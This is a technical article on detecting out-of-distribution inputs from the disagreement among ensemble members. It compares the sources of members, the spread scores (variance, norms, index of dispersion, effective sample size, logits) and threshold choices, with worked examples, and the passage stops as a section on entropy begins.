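# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the spread of ensemble or particle predictions

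## How a group of predictions can flag an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a new input resembles a model's training data. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a newly written 7 is ID and a photograph of a shoe is OOD. The classifier can only choose among the ten digits, so it returns a digit for the shoe too, with no sign that the answer is meaningless. To reject such inputs, a system also needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is and a threshold for rejecting it.

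One way to get the score is to compare the predictions of several models. Models that fit the same training data about equally well should give similar predictions close to that data. Far from it, the data constrain the models less, so their predictions may differ more. The score is the distance between the predictions, here called the spread.

### Why one network's confidence can mislead

A classifier already outputs something that looks like a measure of doubt. It computes one raw number per class, the logit, and passes the logits through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

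$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ is its probability. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Doubling the logits raises the first probability to 0.997. Since logits can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, the top probability can approach 1 in a region with no training examples.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and gave it twelve images of a 1 rotated by increasing angles. For each image they recorded 100 predictions, switching off a random part of the network each time. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the logits of different classes overlapped across the 100 predictions, and the softmax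 output could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. A single prediction would not have revealed this spread.

### From members to a decision

The procedure first obtains the $M$ models, called members, by one of the methods described below, and runs them all on the same input. It then computes one number for the spread of their outputs, such as the variance, and compares it with a threshold.

The threshold should be set on ID data held out from training. Every member has fitted the training examples, so the spread on them is likely to be too small, which would make the threshold too low. One can run the members on, say, a thousand held-out inputs and choose the value that 95% of the spreads fall below. The detector will then wrongly reject about 5% of future ID inputs. This method needs no OOD examples, but it controls only the false-alarm rate. The number of OOD inputs the detector misses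 depends on how much the members disagree on them.

Chen (2022), in *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence*, applied the idea to credit scoring, where lenders know the outcome only for applicants they approved. Chen trained ten small networks to estimate an applicant's probability of default and calculated the variance of their estimates. If the variance was above 0.001, a standard deviation of about three percentage points, Chen flagged the applicant as one the model should not decide directly. Chen then looked for a similar applicant with a better record whom the networks agreed was high risk, and left the remaining cases to people.

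To test the detector, Chen imitated a lender. A first network screened the data and removed everyone with a predicted default probability above 50%, and the ten networks were trained only on the rest. The removed group made up 2.0% of the test set and served as the OOD inputs. The variance rule flagged 5.4% of the test set and caught 96.2% of the OOD group, so nearly two in three flagged applicants were ID. Halving the threshold caught every OOD applicant, presumably with more false alarms. The result may not hold for images, because the data had only ten features and unusual applicants tended to stand out by large values, such as many late payments.

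### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

The argument for using spread depends on a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) explains that aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data-generating process, so even someone who knew the true probabilities could not predict the outcome with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, and more data can in principle reduce it.

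Digit classification can illustrate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, used a dataset that mixes ordinary digits with artificial ones that could belong to more than one class. For a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, a good model should give each class about 0.5, and more training will not reduce this uncertainty, which is aleatoric. If the same model is shown an item of clothing, the uncertainty is epistemic, because no training example determines what the output should be. Suppose every member gives 0.5 to each class for the ambiguous digit, while for the clothing half the members are nearly sure of a 4 and half are nearly sure of a 9. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, so only the spread of the members' predictions distinguishes them.

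Bayesian statistics makes this more precise. Write $\theta$ for a network's parameters and $D$ for the training data. The posterior distribution,

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta),$$

weights each setting of the parameters by its plausibility before training, $p(\theta)$, and by how well it explains the data. Epistemic uncertainty about an input is high when parameter settings with substantial posterior weight give different predictions for it. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large neural network, so a handful of members stands in for it.

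Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either depending on the class of models and the features. For example, a borrower's sudden illness is noise to a model without medical records, but a model with them could partly predict it. Epistemic uncertainty also differs from unfamiliarity. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, treats disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and warns against reading it as a complete anomaly score. Members that extrapolate in the same way will agree even on an input they have no basis for judging.

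Researchers also use OOD detection to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty. In one such test, with ImageNet photographs as ID and two dissimilar image collections as OOD, Hofman and colleagues found that a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, performed clearly better than a single network. This result favours having several members, but it doesn't show whether their spread detects OOD inputs better than their average confidence does, and the literature is divided on that question. Steger and colleagues cite work in which the aleatoric uncertainty of a single model detected OOD data better than an ensemble's disagreement did. In their own digit experiment, an ordinary five-member ensemble showed raised aleatoric uncertainty on the OOD images as well as on the ambiguous digits, so the experiment did not fully reproduce the separation in the example above.

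### Where the members come from

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the simplest approach, which is to train $M$ networks on the full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and random ordering of the examples. They recommended $M = 5$. An older technique trains each network on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the results worse in their experiments. Random starting weights are enough to make the networks differ because training can end in many different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute much of the success of deep ensembles to this variety of solutions.

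Dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, provides ensemble members without extra training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on at prediction time, so each pass through the network uses a different random subset of units and yields a different prediction. They interpreted the passes as samples from an approximate posterior. But the samples all share one set of trained weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

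Variational inference approximates the posterior more explicitly. It replaces each weight with a simple distribution, usually a normal, and adjusts these distributions so that together they match the true posterior as closely as possible. Each draw of the weights gives one member of the ensemble. Storing a variance beside each mean doubles the number of parameters and, as with dropout, the members in common versions stay close to one solution.

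Members can also share most of a network. A shared trunk computes features once, and several small output layers, called heads, each use them to make a prediction. However, the heads can become copies of each other. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, measured how much the predictions of such heads varied on in-distribution images. Even with a penalty that forced the heads' weights apart, the variance was 0.05 thousandths, compared with 22.1 thousandths for an ensemble of full networks. A penalty on the heads' activations raised it to 9.3 thousandths.

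Particles are ensemble members that together approximate the posterior, and they are often trained jointly. Each particle moves toward parameters that fit the data, while a repulsion term pushes it away from the others. A particle may be a whole network or, as in Steger et al., a single head.

The routes put their costs in different places:

| Source of members | Training | Storage | Prediction on one input |
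|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$ full runs, in parallel if desired | $M$ networks | $M$ full passes |
| Dropout left on | one run | one network | one full pass per sample |
| Variational posterior | one slower run | about two networks' worth | one full pass per sample |
| Heads on a shared trunk | one run, plus the heads | one network and $M$ small heads | one pass through the trunk, $M$ cheap heads |
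| Particles as full networks | $M$ networks, trained together | $M$ networks | $M$ full passes |

*neuralGAM* (2025), which describes a statistics package, gives a simple formula for comparing computing times. If training a single network takes $T$ and running it once over the inputs takes $P$, dropout with 150 samples needs about $T + 150P$, and a ten-member ensemble needs $10T + 10P$. Training usually takes far longer than a pass, so dropout is faster for a single batch of predictions. A deployed system trains once but predicts repeatedly, so the ensemble can take less time overall.

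*Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) reports computing times for very small networks that modelled the energies of titanium dioxide structures. On the full dataset, an ensemble of five networks took 1.30 hours to train in total, and two variational networks took 1.16 and 0.91 hours. Predicting on the test set took 0.03 seconds for the ensemble and 0.64 and 0.71 seconds for the variational networks, which drew 20 samples each. Each variational network made four times as many passes as the ensemble, which explains only a factor of four, so most of the gap must come from each pass taking longer.

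Running the passes in parallel saves time but not memory. On small colour images, *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) reports that ten parallel dropout samples use 11.5 times the memory of a single network, and that ten separate networks use 9.5 times.

Fewer members also make the score noisier. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a comparison of models that stand in for engineering simulations, reports a relative error in the estimated standard deviation of about 16% for 20 dropout passes and 35% for five ensemble members. Both figures match the approximation $1/\sqrt{2(S-1)}$ for $S$ normally distributed samples. Even when 20 dropout passes give a precise estimate of the spread, the spread itself may be too small to be useful.

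### The first detectors

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also measured disagreement among classifiers by adding up how far each member's class probabilities lie from the ensemble's average. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They used the total mainly to inspect examples. When members trained on digits were tested on images of letters, they agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

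The field got its disagreement measure from this paper, but the paper's main tests on unknown classes used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the average spreads its probability over many classes. As the number of members grew, entropy on the letters rose much faster for ensembles than for dropout.

Pawlowski, Jaques and Glocker (2017), in *Efficient Variational Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles for Outlier Detection*, turned disagreement into a working detector. They computed its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on a random batch of training data and flagged any input $x$ with disagreement

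$$d_x \ge \mu + 3\sigma.$$

If disagreement on ID inputs followed a bell curve, about 0.1% of them would exceed this threshold. The real share can be larger because disagreement cannot fall below zero and often has a long upper tail. Whatever the distribution, the share is at most 10% if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are correct for new ID inputs, but values estimated from a training batch may not be.

One experiment trained small networks on MNIST, used letters from the notMNIST dataset as the OOD inputs, and compared three sources of ensemble members: separately trained networks, dropout, and draws from a normal distribution fitted to the weights that one network passed through during noisy training. All three caught most of the letters, but only the separately trained networks did so without also flagging many digits. With a more effective training method, the accuracy of ten separately trained networks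 rose from 87.0% to 94.9%, but detection got worse and all three sources raised many false alarms. A threshold set on training data would produce this pattern if the better-fitted members agreed much more closely on their training examples than on new digits, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The draws from the fitted distribution barely differed, with disagreement between 0.001 and 0.01, compared with 0.1 to 1 for the other two sources. Even so, their detection was only slightly worse than dropout's. Pawlowski and colleagues explained that detection depends on how large the disagreement is on OOD inputs relative to ID inputs for the same members, not on its absolute size. Multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the order of the inputs unchanged and scales the threshold $\mu + 3\sigma$ by the same factor. A fixed threshold does not adjust, so one copied from the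 separately trained networks would probably have flagged nothing.

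## Turning the spread into one number: variance, norms and normalisation

For each input, an ensemble of $M$ classifiers produces a table of probabilities, with one row per member and one column for each of the $C$ classes. The entry $p_{mc}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$, so every row sums to one. A detector has to reduce this table to a single score, and two reasonable ways of doing so can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

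### Standard deviations and their norms

The usual first step is to compute the mean and standard deviation of each column:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{mc}, \qquad s_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_{mc}-\mu_c)^2}.$$

This leaves a vector of $C$ standard deviations, and a norm measures its overall size. The L1 norm adds the entries, the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the maximum norm keeps only the largest entry. The square of the L2 norm is the total variance:

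$$V = \sum_c s_c^2.$$

Consider two invented inputs, each with two members and four classes:

- Input A has members (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0).
- Input B has members (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45).

On input A, the members disagree strongly about two classes and all assign zero probability to the other two. On input B, they disagree less, but about every class. The standard deviations are (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) for A and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for B.

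| Score | Input A | Input B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| L2 norm | 0.42 | 0.40 | A |
| Maximum norm | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| Total variance | 0.18 | 0.16 | A |
| Average squared distance between members | 0.72 | 0.64 | A |
| Variance for the predicted class | 0.09 | 0.04 | A |

Squaring gives large entries more weight, so the L2 norm emphasises disagreement concentrated on a few classes, while the L1 norm also gives weight to disagreement spread over many. The L2 and maximum norms can also rank inputs differently. Two members that predict (0.82, 0.09, 0.09, 0) and (0.18, 0.41, 0.41, 0) have standard deviations of 0.32, 0.16, 0.16 and 0. The maximum, 0.32, is higher than A's, but the L2 norm, 0.39, is lower than A's. With only two classes, the probabilities sum to one and so have the same standard deviation. Every norm is then a fixed multiple of that number,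 so the choice of norm doesn't affect how inputs are ranked.

The average squared distance between members looks like a different idea, since it compares them in pairs and never mentions a mean. In fact it is a multiple of the total variance. Write $p_i$ for member $i$'s row and $\mu$ for the average row. The difference $p_i - p_j$ equals $(p_i-\mu)-(p_j-\mu)$, and when the squares are expanded and added over all pairs, the cross terms cancel because the deviations sum to zero. This leaves

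$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2 = \frac{2M}{M-1}\,V.$$

For two members the factor is 4, so 0.18 becomes 0.72 and 0.16 becomes 0.64. A detector can therefore compute the variance instead of making pairwise comparisons, whose number grows with the square of $M$.

The shortcut works only for squared distances. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) averages the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, between the predicted probabilities of each pair of members. With two members this equals the L1 norm of the standard deviations, so it gives 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. With more members the two values can differ. For ordinary ensembles, whose members were too alike, this score was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the entropy of the averaged prediction.

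In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (2021), five networks each forecast a person's path, and the score is the larger of the variances in the two coordinates of the final position. This score depends on the direction of the axes. If two forecasts end two metres apart along one axis, the larger variance is 1 square metre. If they end two metres apart along the diagonal, each coordinate has a variance of 0.5, so the score halves. The total variance is 1 in both cases.

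A detector can also use only the variance of the predicted class, the one with the highest mean probability. In A and B, several classes tie for the highest mean, but their variances are equal, so choosing any of them gives the same score. This score misses disagreement between members about the other classes. For example, members (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) have zero variance for the predicted class but a total variance of 0.125.

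Comparing only each member's top class discards even more information. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tested a measure that is zero whenever the members' top classes agree, and found that it separated CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from other datasets relatively weakly. Mutual information, an entropy-based measure of spread, separated them most reliably of the three measures compared, though according to the paper the result can depend on the kind of shift.

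### What the total variance measures

The total variance also has a justification from probability theory. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the law of total variance. Suppose someone picks a member at random and then draws a class from its probabilities. Let $Y_c$ be 1 if the draw is class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mc}(1-p_{mc}) + s_c^2.$$

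Sale and colleagues treat the first term, the randomness within the members' predictions, as aleatoric uncertainty and the second, the spread between members, as epistemic. Summed over the classes, the total is 0.50 for A (0.32 aleatoric + 0.18 epistemic) and 0.75 for B (0.59 aleatoric + 0.16 epistemic). The outcome is less certain for B, but a smaller share of that uncertainty comes from disagreement between members.

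Sale and colleagues also show that the variance stays the same when every member's probabilities shift by the same amount, whereas mutual information can change. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same because such a shift changes the members' predictions without any gain or loss of knowledge.

They then compared total variance with mutual information as detectors, using ensembles of five networks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, as ID data, total variance reached 0.882 on handwritten digits and 0.959 on Japanese characters, while mutual information reached 0.895 and 0.969. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as OOD data, total variance reached 0.761 and mutual information 0.760.

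Both measures also separated CIFAR-10 almost perfectly from CIFAR-10.2, with scores of 0.999 and 0.998. This is surprising because CIFAR-10.2 is an attempt to reproduce CIFAR-10 with new images. A difference in how the images were prepared might explain the result, so we can learn little about the two measures from this comparison.

### Rescaling that keeps the ranking

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying the same strictly increasing function to every input's final score does not change it.

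The most common variation is dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$, which statisticians prefer because it makes the variance estimate unbiased for independent draws. This multiplies every variance by $M/(M-1)$, which is 2 for two members and 1.25 for five, so it doesn't change how the inputs rank. Dividing by the number of classes also preserves the ranking, as long as all inputs share the same classes. If $M$ varied between inputs, for example because a system stopped sampling early on easy ones, $M/(M-1)$ would vary too, and the ranking could change.

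Taking the square root of the total variance gives the L2 norm and also keeps the order. Summing the square roots of each class's variance instead gives the L1 norm, which moves B ahead of A.

Even a transformation that preserves the order of the scores can change which inputs a detector flags if a formula sets the threshold. Pawlowski and colleagues, for example, flagged scores more than three standard deviations above the ID mean. Suppose half of the ID inputs have a total variance of 0.01 and half have 0.09. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the threshold is 0.17 and the rule flags input A, which scores 0.18. With square roots, the ID scores are 0.1 and 0.3, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.5, so input A passes with a score of 0.42. A threshold that accepts a fixed share of ID inputs, such as 95%, avoids this problem because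 it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Dividing by the class mean

Weights that differ between classes can reorder inputs even when they are fixed in advance. For example, doubling the weight of the last two classes leaves A at 0.18 but raises B from 0.16 to 0.24, which ranks B above A. Sale and colleagues allow such weights when some classes matter more than others, while a later paper on the same measures, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), adds the variances without weights.

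A more common choice is to let the weights depend on the input, by dividing each class's variance by its mean probability. The reason is a limit on the variance itself. A probability is at most 1, so its square is no larger than the probability, and it follows that

$$s_c^2 \le \mu_c(1-\mu_c).$$

A class with a mean probability of 0.01 has a variance of at most 0.0099, however much the members disagree about it. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call this boundary suppression. Dividing the variance by the mean largely removes it. For example, the variance is 0.0001 whether two members give a class probabilities of 0 and 0.02 or 0.49 and 0.51, but the ratio is 0.01 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second.

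The ratio of variance to mean is called the index of dispersion. Its sum over the classes,

$$I = \sum_c \frac{s_c^2}{\mu_c},$$

is 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B, so the normalised score ranks B higher where the total variance ranked A higher. (A class to which every member gives zero contributes nothing.) With two classes, the sum simplifies to $s^2/(\mu(1-\mu))$, which is the variance as a share of the largest value it could have at that mean.

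Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, used this sum to detect OOD inputs. They began with one trained network and learned an interval around each weight, from which they sampled further networks. During this step they penalised the total variance on ID data, so that the samples would agree there, and added a term that kept the intervals from shrinking to nothing. At test time they measured agreement as

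$$\frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{H(\mu)},$$

where $H(\mu)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Low agreement indicates an OOD input. Because the formula adds reciprocals, the result is low only if both $I$ and the entropy are large. An ambiguous digit on which all the samples agree gets a high agreement score despite its high entropy. So does an unfamiliar input on which the samples happen to agree.

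Singh and Mishra defend the extra weight on improbable classes by arguing that networks which agree on the right class should also agree on which classes to reject. With two members each, their method had a lower error rate than a deep ensemble in seven of nine comparisons. But the two methods differed in their members as well as their scores, and no experiment isolated the dispersion term, so its contribution is unknown.

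Toure and Stephens derived nearly the same quantity differently, by approximating the entropy with a quadratic around the averaged prediction. They found that half of $I$ approximates mutual information. The factor $1/\mu_c$ comes from the curvature of the entropy, which is greatest for small probabilities.

Their score deliberately breaks the condition that Sale and colleagues wanted. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give one of them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 on one input and 0.95 and 0.85 on another. The variance is 0.0025 for both inputs, but the index sum is 0.010 for the first and 0.028 for the second. The second pair disagrees more when measured in odds, since 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and 0.85 means less than 6 to 1, while both probabilities in the first pair are close to even odds. Whether the two disagreements are equal depends on the scale used to measure them,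 and the condition is appropriate only if the right scale is probability.

In experiments, the normalised score performs modestly better than the total variance, but the size of the advantage depends on the ensemble members. Toure and Stephens used networks with a variational posterior and obtained an AUROC of 0.735 for the normalised sum and 0.710 for the total variance, with clothing as ID and Japanese characters as OOD. On hospital records, with intensive-care patients as ID and newborns as OOD, the figures were 0.815 and 0.778. With a deep ensemble on the same records, the two scores performed nearly the same, at 0.753 and 0.750.

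The hospital data also show why a large average difference does not guarantee good detection. On average, the total variance was 1.71 times as high on newborns as on ID patients and the normalised sum was 1.62 times as high, yet the normalised sum separated the groups better. Most total variances in both groups were near zero, but a few very large ones raised the averages without helping to separate the remaining patients by group.

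Dividing by the mean becomes a problem when there are many classes, because most of them then have tiny means. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, Toure and Stephens found that their approximation was 1.17 times the mutual information for a variational model and 1.89 times for dropout. An excess that varies from input to input can change how the inputs are ranked, although a constant factor would not. Toure and Stephens did not test OOD detection with that many classes.

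### Comparing the spread with the decision margin

A score can also relate the spread to the gap between the two leading classes. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, do this with a signal-to-noise ratio. Write $\mu_{(1)}$ and $\mu_{(2)}$ for the highest and second-highest mean probabilities, $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(2)}$ for the standard deviations of those two classes, and $\varepsilon$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Their score $U$ is

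$$R = \frac{\mu_{(1)}-\mu_{(2)}}{s_{(1)}+s_{(2)}+\varepsilon}, \qquad U = 1-\left(1-e^{-R}\right)\mu_{(1)}.$$

Suppose the leading means are 0.7 and 0.2. If both standard deviations are 0.05, $R$ is 5 and $U$ is 0.30. If both are 0.25, $R$ falls to 1 and $U$ rises to 0.56, so more spread gives a higher score, as it should.

The score also depends on more than the spread. If the members agree exactly and one class leads, $R$ is very large and $U$ becomes $1-\mu_{(1)}$, one minus the average confidence. If the two leading classes tie, $R$ is zero and $U$ is 1, whatever the spread. Inputs A and B both have ties, so both get the maximum score. An ambiguous digit that every member splits evenly between two classes would also get the maximum score, even though the members agree.

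Because the formula combines the spread with a mean, the choice between dividing by $M$ and by $M-1$ can now change how inputs rank. Gillis and colleagues divide by $M-1$. With two members, the input above then scores 0.56, and an input whose leading means are 0.5 and 0.3 and whose standard deviations are 0.02 scores 0.50. Dividing by $M$ instead shrinks all the standard deviations by a factor of about 1.4. The first score falls to 0.47 while the second stays at 0.50, so the order reverses.

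Gillis and colleagues restrict the score to two classes because they want to know whether to trust a prediction, and disagreement about remote classes has little bearing on that. The effect is visible when there are many classes. For ensembles of five networks, the rank correlation between their score and mutual information was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-100. The score's correlation with a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of members was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100. Their reasoning is weaker for OOD detection, where disagreement about remote classes may indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

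### Probabilities or logits

All the scores so far use probabilities, which the softmax confines between 0 and 1. A probability's standard deviation can never exceed 0.5, and the total variance stays below 1, so no single class or input can dominate the score just because its values are large. But when confident members all favour the same class, their probabilities can be almost identical even if their logits are far apart. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits. Gaps of 5 and 10 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, which differ by less than 0.007, while gaps of 0 and 1 give 0.50 and 0.73.

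Logits preserve these differences, but their variance can change even when the predicted probabilities do not. Adding the same constant $b$ to all of one member's logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^b$, and this factor cancels between numerator and denominator, as *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) explains. For example, members with logits (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) predict identical probabilities, yet the logits for each class have a standard deviation of 5 and the total logit variance is 75.

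Nothing in ordinary classification training fixes this constant directly. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) points out that members can vary wildly in their logits while making consistent predictions. The remedy is to subtract from each member's logits a reference value computed from those same logits. The simplest is their mean:

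$$\tilde z_{mc} = z_{mc} - \bar z_m, \qquad \bar z_m = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c z_{mc}.$$

A constant added to the whole row raises $\bar z_m$ by the same amount and disappears. Both members in the example become (2.33, −0.67, −1.67), and the variance is zero. In general,

$$\sum_c \mathrm{Var}(z_c) = \sum_c \mathrm{Var}(\tilde z_c) + C\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar z),$$

where each variance is taken across members. There are no cross terms because each centred row sums to zero. The last term is the part of the logit variance that has no effect on any prediction, and centring removes exactly that part.

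The 2023 distillation paper subtracts the log-sum-exp of the logits instead, and notes that subtracting the mean or the largest logit would also work. All three remove the arbitrary constant, but their variances differ. Subtracting the log-sum-exp turns the logits into log-probabilities, while subtracting the largest logit measures each class relative to the member's top-scoring class. By the equation above, subtracting the mean always gives the smallest total variance of the three, and the other two can rank inputs differently.

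Logits remain unbounded after centring. Two members that give a class probabilities of one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million differ by 9.2 in log-probability, although both probabilities are negligible. With hundreds of classes, such differences can contribute more to the spread than real disagreement about the most probable classes.

*Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* uses logit spread to correct an ensemble's confidence. It computes the standard deviation of each class's logit across members, averages these over the classes and rescales the result. It then divides the averaged logits by this number before applying the softmax. The average is an L1 norm divided by the number of classes, $C$. Dividing by this constant doesn't change how inputs rank by spread, but dividing each input's logits by its own spread can change how they rank by confidence.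 For example, with two classes, an input with a logit gap of 4 has a confidence of 0.982, and one with a gap of 6 has a confidence of 0.998. If their divisors are 1 and 3, the second input's gap shrinks to 2 and its confidence falls to 0.88, below that of the first. Unless the logits are centred first, a constant added to all of one member's logits will also increase the divisor and lower the confidence, even though it doesn't affect that member's softmax.

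### Spread relative to the mean

The scores that divide by a mean have a counterpart from work on generative models, which assign a probability density to a whole input, such as an image. These models sometimes give OOD images a higher density than ID images, so low density is an unreliable warning. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed measuring how much several such models disagree about the density. Let $x_m$ be the density that member $m$ assigns to the input. Their score is

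$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}, \qquad w_m = \frac{x_m}{\sum_j x_j}.$$

If all members assign the same density, every weight is $1/M$ and $D$ equals $M$. If one member's density is much larger than the others, $D$ is close to 1. A low $D$ therefore means the members disagree, which suggests an OOD input.

Statisticians call $D$ the effective sample size. If the input were added to the training data, Bayes' rule would multiply each member's posterior weight by the density that member assigned to the input. $D$ estimates how many equally weighted members the reweighted ensemble would be equivalent to. An input that would leave all the weight on one or two members is very informative about which model is right, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that such an input is unlikely to resemble the training data.

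The score depends only on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, or CV. Let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the $x_m$, dividing by $M$. The sum of the $x_m$ is $M\mu$ and the sum of their squares is $M(\mu^2+s^2)$, so

$$D = \frac{(M\mu)^2}{M(\mu^2+s^2)} = \frac{M}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}.$$

$D$ therefore ranks inputs by relative spread. The values 8 and 12 have a standard deviation of 2 and a CV of 0.2, while 1 and 3 have a standard deviation of 1 and a CV of 0.5. The second pair looks more like an OOD input because its $D$ is lower (1.60 against 1.92), even though its absolute spread is smaller.

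Relative spread suits densities because they can differ between images by many orders of magnitude. If two members' log-densities differ by 3, $D$ is 1.10 whether the log-densities are near −100 or near −5,000. The absolute standard deviation of the densities would depend almost entirely on their overall magnitude.

The index of dispersion also measures relative spread. Since $s_c^2/\mu_c$ equals $\mu_c$ times the squared CV of class $c$, the sum $I$ is an average of the squared CVs, weighted by the mean probabilities. Both possible classes in input A have a CV of 0.6, and all four in B have a CV of 0.8, so $I$ is 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B, as found earlier. Applied to the probability of the predicted class, $D$ is 1.47 for A and 1.22 for B, so by this measure too, B has more disagreement.

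In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) applied the score to classifiers, using the logit of the predicted class in place of the density. Raina chose logits because softmax probabilities are often overconfident on OOD inputs. Computing the weights requires positive numbers, so Raina replaced any logit at or below zero with a tiny positive constant, such as $10^{-15}$.

The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, makes sense only if zero has a fixed meaning, which it does not for raw logits. If two members give a class logits of 4 and 6, the CV is 0.2. Adding 10 to every logit of both members leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the CV to 0.07. The score can still work in practice if training produces logits with a fairly stable level. Dividing by the mean also makes the score depend on average confidence. If OOD inputs tend to have lower leading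 logits, their CV will be higher even when the members' absolute spread is the same, so disagreement alone may not explain good detection with this score.

Raina tested two related scores from the literature on generative models. One is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the $x_m$, and the other is the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_m w_m \log w_m$. When the spread is small, both carry almost the same information as $D$. Write each value as $x_m = \mu(1+\delta_m)$, where the $\delta_m$ average to zero and their squares average to $\mathrm{CV}^2$. For small $\delta_m$, $\log x_m$ is close to $\log\mu+\delta_m$, so the standard deviation of the logarithms is close to the CV. Expanding the other two scores in the same way gives

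$$-\sum_m w_m\log w_m \approx \log M - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{CV}^2, \qquad \log D \approx \log M - \mathrm{CV}^2.$$

Each of the three scores then either increases or decreases as the CV increases, so they rank inputs in nearly the same order once their signs are aligned. For values of 9 and 11, for example, the CV is 0.1000 and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.1003. Raina's results fit this account. With 500 sampled networks, the three scores' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 percentage points in each of four tests with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and by at most 0.15 points in each of four with handwritten digits.

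$D$ and the standard deviation of the logarithms can disagree when one member is far from the rest. Four members with values 10, 10, 10 and 0.1 have a $D$ of 3.02, close to the 3.00 for values 10, 10, 10 and 30. The standard deviations of the logarithms are 1.99 and 0.48, because a logarithm exaggerates differences near zero. Replacing negative logits with $10^{-15}$ creates an extreme case. If 499 of 500 members have a logit of 10 and the last has a negative one, $D$ falls only from 500 to 499, while the standard deviation of the logarithms rises from 0 to 1.65. Raina regarded negative leading logits as outliers for both ID and OOD inputs, which would explain why the two measures did not diverge in these tests.

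## Spread measured by entropy and divergence

Entropy offers another way to measure how far the members' predictions lie from each other. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

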